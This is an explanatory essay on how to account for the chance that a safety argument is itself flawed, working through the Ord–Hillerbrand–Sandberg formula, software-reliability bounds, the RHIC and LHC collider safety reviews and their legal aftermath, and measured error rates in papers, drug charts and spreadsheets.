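# Accounting for the chance that an AI safety argument is itself flawed

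## What does a calculated risk leave out?

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning meant to show that a system or activity is safe enough. Engineers write such arguments for nuclear reactors and aircraft, physicists have written them for particle colliders, and researchers now write them for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these arguments conclude with a probability of an accident or catastrophe, which tends to be very small when the stakes are high.

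Suppose experts report that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued that a reader would be wrong to simply adopt this figure, because the experts calculated it on the assumption that their own reasoning is correct. The experts may have used a wrong theory, oversimplified the situation or made an arithmetic error, and the chance of such a mistake may be much larger than one in a billion. Among a billion arguments that all look sound, many would have hidden flaws. The paper, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, gives a formula for correcting the reported figure.

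The observation applies to any safety argument, whether or not it concludes with a number. Three forms are common in work on AI. A proof shows mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do or avoid. A harm bound is a computed upper limit on the probability that an AI's actions cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives one that holds only with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for misleading data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sketches one with the claim that harms without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000.

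### The formula

Let X be the event that the catastrophe occurs, and A the event that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory and model are adequate to the question and its steps contain no error that matters. Then ¬A is the event that the argument is flawed. P(X) is the probability of the catastrophe, and P(X|A) is its probability if the argument is sound.

The catastrophe can come about in only two ways: it occurs and the argument is sound, or it occurs and the argument is unsound. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

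P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The probability that two things both hold equals the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to both terms yields the formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

In words, the total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the probability that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is unsound times the probability that it is unsound. This formula follows from the axioms of probability. Ord and colleagues interpret the experts' figure of one in a billion as P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound, and note that the report leaves out the other quantities.

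The experts could not have allowed for every possible flaw within the same argument. A careful author can allow for the failure of part of the reasoning, for example by adding a second route to the same conclusion. But Ord and colleagues point out that allowing for the failure of the whole argument would require a further argument about the first, which could have flaws of its own. They accept that this applies to their own paper too.

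They also draw the situation as a square whose area represents all the possibilities. In the experts' picture, a sliver of the square is black, for the catastrophe, and the rest is white. In the corrected picture, the black and white areas shrink sideways to make room for a grey strip, as wide as the chance that the argument is unsound. The experts' calculation doesn't show how much of the strip should be black.

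For their worked example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid and that the best estimate of the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. They suppose too that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument failed, and put that probability at one in a thousand as well. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which covers the case where the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

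The same sum shows where further work would lower the total most. If the experts refined their analysis and lowered their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by about a tenth of one percent. It would fall almost tenfold if colleagues checked the argument and cut the chance of a flaw from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

Ord and colleagues chose both one-in-a-thousand figures for illustration, although they argue from the rate at which journals retract papers that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is usually harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. "Unsound" covers everything from a misprinted constant to a mistaken theory of matter, and the catastrophe may be far more likely under some of these failures than under others. They claim only that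 crude estimates are enough to change how one should look at certain very small risks.

The formula also covers arguments that a catastrophe is impossible, such as a valid proof of safety. P(X|A) is then zero, so the first term vanishes, but P(X) still equals P(X|¬A) P(¬A), which can be greater than zero.

### What the argument alone can support

A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, just as a bridge may stand even if an engineer made a mistake in showing that it would. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound can therefore be more than 90 percent sure that the system is safe.

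Confidence in safety is 1 − P(X), and it divides in the same way as the risk:

1 − P(X) = P(¬X|A) P(A) + P(¬X|¬A) P(¬A)

The first term is the confidence that comes from the argument. Since P(¬X|A) is at most 1, this term cannot exceed P(A), however strong the argument's conclusion. This limit applies only to the first term. The second term is the confidence that would remain if the argument were found to have failed, and it must come from another source, such as experience with similar systems or a general belief that such catastrophes are rare.

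Suppose an argument has a 0.9 probability of being sound and rules out catastrophe if it is. If it is unsound, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1. The overall probability of catastrophe is then P(X) = (0 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01, so confidence in safety is 99 percent. Of those 99 percentage points, 90 come from the case where the argument is sound and 9 from the case where it is unsound but no catastrophe occurs.

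Glenn Shafer of Rutgers University gives an everyday example of the same structure in his lecture slides *Probability judgement* (2016). He assigns a probability of 0.9 to his friend Betty being reliable, and she tells him that a tree limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, the statement is true; if she is unreliable, it may be true or false. Her word alone therefore justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and zero, not 0.1, that no limb fell, because an unreliable witness gives no reason to believe the opposite of what she says. The remaining 0.1 stays uncommitted until other evidence arrives. Shafer finds this way of weighing testimony as early as 1699, in the work of George Hooper.

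The example reaches 99 percent confidence by splitting the unassigned tenth of the probability, nine parts to safety and one to catastrophe. That split needs a reason, and the reason cannot come from the argument under examination. Without one, we can conclude only that P(X) lies between 0 and 0.1, and that confidence in safety lies between 90 and 100 percent.

### The worst case

The pessimistic end of that range has a general form. Neither P(X|¬A) nor P(A) can exceed 1, and putting 1 in place of each gives an upper limit:

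P(X) ≤ P(X|A) + P(¬A)

The risk is at most the stated risk plus the chance that the argument is flawed. For the report with the one-in-a-billion figure, the limit is 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³, or about one in a thousand. Only someone who accepts that the catastrophe would still be unlikely if the argument failed can lower this to one in a million. The difference depends entirely on P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is the quantity with the least evidence behind it.

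Safety engineers had derived nearly the same inequality a year before the paper on catastrophic risks. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, considered an expert who has to judge a piece of safety-critical software by its probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails on an occasion when the wider system needs it. The expert does not know this probability and cannot say exactly how likely each possible value is. All that the expert will say is that the value lies below some number y, with confidence 1 − x. Bloomfield and colleagues looked for the worst state of affairs that fits this statement. The expert's confidence in values below y could all sit at y itself, and the remaining doubt x could all sit at 1, which describes a system that always fails. The average of the two is

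(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

and the expert must believe that the chance of failure on the next demand is no greater than this. With P(¬A) as the doubt x and P(X|A) as the claim y, the expression is the slightly tighter version of the inequality above, since the product xy is negligible when both numbers are small. One difference remains: x measures doubt about the claim, while P(¬A) measures doubt about the argument. A flawed argument may have a true conclusion, so doubt about the claim can be the smaller of the two.

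The bound requires an expert to be very confident. Suppose a plant needs software that fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and the expert leaves a margin by arguing for one failure in 10,000. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that the expert would need 99.91 percent confidence in the better figure to show that the software meets the requirement. Even if the expert argued that the software was perfect, 99.9 percent confidence would leave a one in 1,000 chance of failure under the bound, all of it from doubt. For a requirement of one in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999 percent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts are unlikely ever to claim that much confidence, or to be believed if they did.

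In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues found the bound too conservative for practical use when it rests on an expert's initial judgement alone. They also showed that it falls as a system operates without failure. If an expert is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the bound starts at 0.0105 and drops to 0.00057, close to the original claim, after 50 demands without a failure. It drops because a single success rules out a system that always fails, and further successes make high failure rates less and less plausible. The improvement depends on a record of operation that resembles real use, which an untried system does not have.

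Doubt about an argument has changed the figures in a real licensing decision. The software in the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, originally had to have a probability of failure on demand of at most one in 10,000. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in this figure. A review of the safety case for the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. It remained unclear how confident the assessors were in the weaker figure, or how confident they needed to be. In slides for a workshop on dependable computing, Strigini (2023) was still urging engineers to report their confidence in an argument alongside the claims that hold if it is correct.

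### Small probabilities and high stakes

The correction makes little difference to most estimates. A rearrangement of the formula makes the reason visible:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The left side is how much doubt changes the stated risk. It equals the chance of a flaw times the difference between the risk without the argument and the risk with it. The following results keep both unknown quantities at one in a thousand, as in the worked example.

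| Stated risk | Corrected risk | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0999 | Slightly lower |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million | Doubled |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | A thousand times higher |
| Zero | 1 in a million | No longer impossible |

Each of these shifts is tiny in absolute terms, so it matters only when the stakes are large. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths. Ord and colleagues contrast this with an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire, which does not justify a second analysis.

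Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that doubt about an argument makes a risk more uncertain but not higher, since the experts may just as well have overestimated it. They agree that this is true of an arbitrary estimate, and in the top row of the table doubt lowers the figure. But when experts have put a risk at one in a billion, there is hardly any room for it to be lower and much more room for it to be higher. Doubt raises the estimate as long as the catastrophe would have a probability above one in a billion if the argument were flawed. Conversely, doubt about an argument for near-certain disaster lowers the probability of disaster.

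### Theory, model and calculation

A single number for P(A) is hard to defend. Ord and colleagues make the task more manageable by assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Their example is the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity, which is too general to give that probability by itself. The model applies the theory to this asteroid. It specifies the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, and what to leave out, such as the asteroid's inner structure or the pull of other planets. The calculations then use the model to produce a probability of impact.

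A theory or model has to be adequate, but it does not have to be true in every respect. It is adequate if it predicts the relevant features of the system as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for describing the orbitals of electrons. A climate model may be adequate for forecasting average global temperature but not for judging how people in a given region will fare, since that depends on local temperature and rainfall.

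With T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations, the probability that the argument is sound becomes:

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

The model's term is conditional on the theory because the model is derived from the theory. The term for the calculations is unconditional because Ord and colleagues assume that the calculations are equally likely to be correct whether or not the theory and model are adequate. This is a simplification, since a team that is careless in its modelling may also be careless in its arithmetic, in which case the product somewhat understates P(A).

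Splitting the chance of a flaw into theory, model and calculation shows where most of the doubt comes from. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory is adequate with probability 0.999, the model is adequate with probability 0.99, and the calculations are correct with probability 0.995. Then P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is about 0.984, and the chance of a flaw is about 1.6 percent. Most of that chance comes from the model, so even a perfect check of the arithmetic would remove less than a third of it.

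Each kind of failure has happened in serious work. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because Lockheed Martin software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the device produced 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew of radioactive decay and the heat it generates. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of theory, but say the same omission today would be a failure of the model.

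Risk analysts commonly divide uncertainty into two categories, model and parameter. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adds a third category, completeness. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.) Parameter uncertainty concerns the values that go into the assessment, such as the failure rate of a pump, and analysts usually handle it by entering a range of values and recording the resulting range. Model uncertainty concerns the approach and assumptions, such as how to represent a leaking pump seal. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the assessment omits. For items missing from the assessment's scope, the guidance describes conservative or bounding analyses.

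In the scheme of Ord and colleagues, the parameters are only one component of the model. The more important difference is that varying the parameters does not reveal mistakes that nobody has noticed. If an analyst runs a thousand plausible pump failure rates through a program with a bug, the bug distorts all thousand results, and the width of their spread does not reveal it. The same is true of a mistaken background theory that every run assumes. The nuclear industry standard on which the NRC guidance builds requires a peer review of each assessment, which makes an undetected mistake less likely. But the review does not include the remaining chance of a mistake in the final figure, which is the purpose of P(T), P(M|T) and P(C).

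### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on the reasoning forum LessWrong, the essayist Scott Alexander (2010) puts the same idea into everyday terms. He imagines that a model built by the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight gives the incumbent a more than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and that a reader knows nothing else about the election. Alexander's own confidence in a win would be much lower, because more than once in a billion times, a political scientist writes a model that has nothing to do with reality, a programmer leaves in a bug that ruins the results, or a staff member attaches the numbers to the wrong candidates. He calls the model's figure the internal level of confidence. The external level is the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

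Alexander also answers the objection that the error could go either way, and his answer goes beyond the point that a tiny probability has little room to fall. He says that before seeing any evidence, one would give the incumbent a 50 percent chance. Only strong information can justify moving far from that starting point, or prior, and a flaw in the model weakens the information, so the estimate moves back towards 50 percent. He compares this to a person who reports hallucinating an angel that announced the same one-in-a-billion odds. Nobody would accept that figure just because it was as likely to be too high as too low.

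This suggests setting P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues found so hard to estimate, to the probability that seemed right before the argument came along. Let X be the incumbent's defeat, and suppose that the forecast is sound with probability 0.99. With a prior of 0.5, the chance of defeat is about 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200. Alexander remarks in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win about 90 percent of the time. With a prior of 0.1, the chance of defeat is about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The forecast's stated chance of one in a billion barely affects either result.

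Alexander derives a rule of thumb from the same reasoning. An argument that is sound with probability 99 percent can reduce the probability of the event it argues against by a factor of a hundred at most, however low a probability the argument gives. The rule is exact only if a failed argument provides no evidence, leaving the reader with the prior. Many flaws are less damaging. A calculation with a small slip may still be good evidence that the risk is low, in which case P(X|¬A) is below the prior and the reduction can exceed a hundredfold.

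Some tiny probabilities need no correction. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and Alexander sees no reason to raise that figure in case he has misunderstood lotteries. The organisers may have rigged the draw, but they are no more likely to have rigged it for this ticket holder than for any other. One in a billion is the prior here, and no argument has moved the estimate away from it.

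A mathematical theorem with a proof is at the opposite end. Its internal probability of being true is 100 percent, so the only remaining doubt is whether someone has made a mistake. Alexander considers that doubt a practical matter, since mathematicians have overturned many proofs they once accepted.

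## What happened when the correction was applied to particle colliders?

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the safety arguments for two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, was about to start up when they wrote in 2008. Critics feared either machine might destroy the Earth, and physicists had replied with detailed safety reports.

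### The feared events and the cosmic-ray argument

The critics worried about three possible events. A collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many "strange" quarks besides the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could absorb atomic nuclei until it had converted the whole planet into the same kind of matter. A collision might also trigger vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent disturbance could push it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light. Finally, a collision might create a microscopic black hole that then consumed the Earth.

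The physicists' main empirical reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing collisions like those in the colliders for billions of years. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth alone has already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the same reasoning against vacuum decay. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened near enough and long enough ago for any effects to have reached us. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹, which puts the chance of it causing vacuum decay at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

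For strangelets and black holes, the comparison has a weakness, because a cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest and the products fly off at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products may hardly move. A slow strangelet could settle into the surrounding matter, while a fast one would probably break up in its next collision. The Moon may have survived bombardment by cosmic rays only because no strangelet made there slowed down in one piece.

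### Thirty steps to two in a billion

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed this loophole and looked at a closer natural match for a collider's collisions: two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on in space. Strangelets from such a collision would be slow, so they would drift in the interstellar gas, end up inside newly forming stars, and convert those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues calculated from this rate that a single RHIC collision has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹ of making a dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the annual risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

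Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error is

P(¬A) = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

The chance of an error is 0.3 percent, about 1.5 million times the stated bound. Even if only one of the 30 steps could be wrong, the chance would still be 50,000 times the bound.

At the assumed error rate per step, the corrected risk stays near two in a billion only if P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is below about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

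The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent had come close to the same point eight years before Ord and colleagues. To show that a risk is below some figure, Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, argued, one needs at least that level of confidence in every hypothesis behind the bound. Playing devil's advocate, he described several ways in which the supernova argument could fail:

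- Strangelets that last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years would decay in space before they reached a star. On Earth they could still do their damage.
- Strangelets might become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas, yet grow when they absorb heavier nuclei on Earth.
- Recoil from repeated decays might speed up a strangelet in space until it broke apart in a later collision.

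All of these would be failures of the model.

In the revised version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat both the Moon argument and the supernova argument. They relied on theory instead. For a disaster to occur, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last and be negatively charged, and gold collisions would have to be able to make such lumps. They considered each of these conditions unlikely. They added that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. This amounts to claiming that P(X|¬A) is very small when A is the cosmic-ray argument. It is the right kind of reply to the correction, although they gave no figure for the probability.

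### A gap in the evidence from survival

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) described a different problem. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived. Suppose that vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. A few planets would still survive for billions of years by luck, and everyone able to study the question would live on one of them. They would see a long record of survival, just as we do, so our own survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

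The gap matters less for strangelets and black holes. They could have destroyed other planets or stars without killing us, so we could have seen the destruction, but the other planets and many very old stars are intact. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because the destruction arrives with the light that would reveal it. The gap therefore weakens the figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ the most.

Tegmark and Bostrom replaced the evidence of survival with the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers would live on planets much older than ours. By comparing the Earth's date with a model of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that natural catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They took from the RHIC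 review the suggestion that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. The annual risk from accelerators is then at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁻¹²

This bound is 2,000 times lower than Dar and colleagues' bound, but it also assumes that the rate of catastrophes is roughly constant, the model of planet formation is adequate, the reasoning about observers is valid, and the factor of a thousand is correct.

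Kent disputed the repair almost at once, arguing in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005) that it contained a "fundamental error". If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. The calculation works only for catastrophes that can also stop a planet from forming. A strangelet that passed through before the solar system existed would be unlikely to do that, but vacuum decay would. Tegmark and Bostrom derived their limit from vacuum decay, so Kent's objection does not clearly defeat it.

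His other objection applies to all the scenarios. Under conservative assumptions, which Jaffe and colleagues had themselves described, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. The bound then rises to 10⁻¹⁰, and nobody had shown that the chance that those assumptions were true was small compared with 10⁻¹².

Ord and colleagues see the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found as a demonstrated flaw in an argument that a laboratory had relied on for five years. The dispute over how to repair it also supports their case, since it shows how hard it is to be sure that a correction is sound.

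### Three arguments about black holes

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), traces how the argument that colliders would not create dangerous black holes changed over time. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but have never observed. A year later a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it. Two successive grounds for confidence had come into doubt within five years, although none of this was evidence that black holes were dangerous.

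Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, then built an analysis that did not depend on Hawking radiation alone. They first gave reasons to expect these black holes to decay rapidly, with an expected lifetime of around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Several independent derivations support Hawking's result. More generally, quantum mechanics allows a black hole made from ordinary particles to turn back into ordinary particles, because no conservation law forbids it.

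Next they supposed that black holes do not decay. Most would carry an electric charge, because they form when charged quarks collide. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays produce, and both have survived. Only neutral black holes could have passed through, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is not evidence that neutral ones are safe. But the process that would neutralise a black hole rests on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles fail, the black holes probably stay charged, and the cosmic-ray argument works.

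Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that black holes are stable and neutral. How fast one would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, the solar system will end naturally before the black hole grows dangerous. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have created black holes inside white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars, and these black holes would have destroyed the white dwarfs long ago. But astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these results applies at any distance. Where the physics was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest growth in white dwarfs.

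Ord and colleagues praised this design because each argument reduces some of the doubt that the previous one leaves. Some doubt remains because a single mistake, such as one in the model of cosmic rays, could weaken more than one argument.

### The test for the LHC

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues therefore asked how small the unknown quantities would have to be for the risk to be acceptable.

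The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. Then

P(X) ≤ 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

The part of the risk that comes from a flawed argument, P(X|¬A) P(¬A), cannot be larger than the total. Ord and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 arguments of this apparent quality has a serious error. That gives

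P(X|¬A) ≤ (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.0015

So the probability of disaster, given that the safety argument is flawed, has to be below 0.15 percent. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, which they thought more realistic, the limit drops to 0.015 percent.

Ord and colleagues considered it too bold to assume a figure below 0.15 percent without a substantive argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final, and that a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics should study P(¬A), P(X|¬A), the acceptable number of deaths and the value of future generations. They did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous or estimate the probability of disaster. They acknowledged that independent checks could greatly reduce the chance of a flaw. A defender of the LHC could pass their test by giving good reasons for a very low P(X|¬A), such as the general implausibility of planet-destroying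 particles.

### How physicists stated the risk

Part of the problem was how physicists described their results. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found that the first version of the RHIC review put upper bounds of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, and called them "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the phrase and refined their calculations, which lowered the bounds by a factor of ten. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

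Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but Kent pointed out that this does not follow from a bound of two in a billion a year. At that rate, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over the period is one, so the bound is compatible with the Earth's probable destruction.

Kent also multiplied their bound for ten years of operation, 2 × 10⁻⁸, by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Kent then compared the bound with the British standard for radioactive waste, which tolerates about a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing around five people. Scaled up to the world's population, this standard requires a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

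He stressed that all these figures are upper limits, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. His own paper shows how easily errors slip in. It gave one of the RHIC bounds as twice the correct value until Johnson queried the figure and Kent corrected it in 2015.

At CERN, physicists stopped giving probabilities. Johnson describes a 2008 talk at which a listener praised John Ellis, the lead author of CERN's safety review, for wisely avoiding the word "probability". Ellis replied, "Absolutely." In 2007, CERN's chief scientific officer had told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability zero, not very small. Such caution is reasonable because the public may mistake an upper limit for an estimate, but without a number, nobody can compare the risk with an agreed standard.

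In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. This figure holds only if the astrophysical model is adequate.

### The legal response

Opponents of the LHC went to court, but no judge evaluated the physics. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) proposed that courts in such cases examine whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might be faulty, and whether credulity, neglect or bias might have affected the result.

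American law also leaves government laboratories largely free to judge their own risks. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that US regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC although one model in its safety review put the upper bound on the risk at one in 10,000, and later upgraded the machine without a new safety assessment. The statute that lets people sue the federal government for injuries only provides compensation afterwards, so it would not help if an experiment destroyed the Earth.

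Johnson's 2017 work adopts the argument of Ord and colleagues. Because a judge cannot calculate the chance that a safety assessment is wrong, Johnson recommends examining the circumstances in which the scientists reached their conclusion. One consideration is whether they had a career interest in the experiment, and four of the five scientists who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in its own theory division. Others are how many discretionary assumptions the reasoning contains and whether the scientists apply the same standards elsewhere. Johnson's example of inconsistent standards is the physicist Lisa Randall, who dismissed the danger from the LHC as negligible but warned that financial experts had overlooked the risk of false assumptions. These considerations can help a court judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, but they are little help in estimating the probability of disaster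 if it is flawed, on which the 0.15 percent test depends.

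## How often do careful arguments turn out to be flawed?

The correction needs a value for P(¬A), the probability that an argument contains an error that matters. Too few safety arguments have known outcomes for a direct estimate, but researchers have counted errors in related work, such as journal papers, drug charts and mathematical proofs. The error rates range from less than one in 10,000 to almost nine in ten. They vary so much partly because some are per step and others per document, and partly because many of the errors would not have changed a conclusion.

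### Retracted papers

Ord and colleagues began with retractions, in which journals withdraw papers that readers should no longer rely on. A count in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical articles, gave a raw rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one paper in 16,000. The researchers who made the count modelled what the rate would be if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and got between one in 1,000 and one in 100. This estimate depends on top journals retracting more papers because they receive more scrutiny, so it is too high if they also attract more fraud.

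The raw retraction rate has since risen. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) covers 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021, of which journals had retracted about 31,000. The rate was 0.12 percent for works published in 2021, and it doubled about every 5.6 years over the whole period.

Many of these retractions are for misconduct, which Ord and colleagues set aside. They cited a finding that 62 percent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional errors. The share due to error now seems to be much lower, at least in medicine. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found that 75.3 percent of 381 retracted papers in that field involved misconduct, and only 14.9 percent involved data errors without misconduct. If that 14.9 percent held across science, journals would have retracted about one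 in 5,600 papers from 2021 for honest error.

Retractions also depend on a publisher's willingness to retract. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 per 10,000 at Hindawi. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose digital library opened in 1997, retracted nothing until 2020 and calls its threshold "extremely high". Some of the papers it published in those 23 years very likely contained serious mistakes. Because flawed papers can go unretracted, Ord and colleagues treat a field's retraction rate as a lower bound on its rate of serious flaws.

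### Slips in calculation

Hospital staff have strong reasons to get doses right, but the studies that Ord and colleagues collected found errors in 1.2 to 31 percent of drug charts, with a median of roughly 5 percent of administrations. Between 15 and 40 percent of those errors concerned the dose, so the dose error rate was about 1 to 2 percent. Ord and colleagues assumed that risk analysts are better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but that their error rate is not many orders of magnitude lower. They estimated one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. At this rate, an argument with 30 calculations would have a 3 percent chance of containing a mistake, ten times the figure they used for the supernova argument about RHIC.

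They also cite audits that found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in real use. People may have prepared these spreadsheets as carefully as the doses, because a spreadsheet can contain many formulas. If one formula in 100 is wrong, a spreadsheet with 210 formulas has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one error. The audit figure also doesn't show how many of the errors affected a decision.

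For published statistics, Ord and colleagues gave an error rate of about 11 percent, taken from *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers* (García-Berthou and Alcaraz, 2004). A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect, and it can be recomputed from two other numbers that papers often report. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found that the published p-value did not match the recomputed one for 21 of 181 results in *Nature* and 7 of 63 in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). One *Nature* paper, for example, gave 0.014 where the correct value was 0.0014. At least one such error appeared in 12 of the 32 *Nature* papers and 3 of the 12 BMJ papers.

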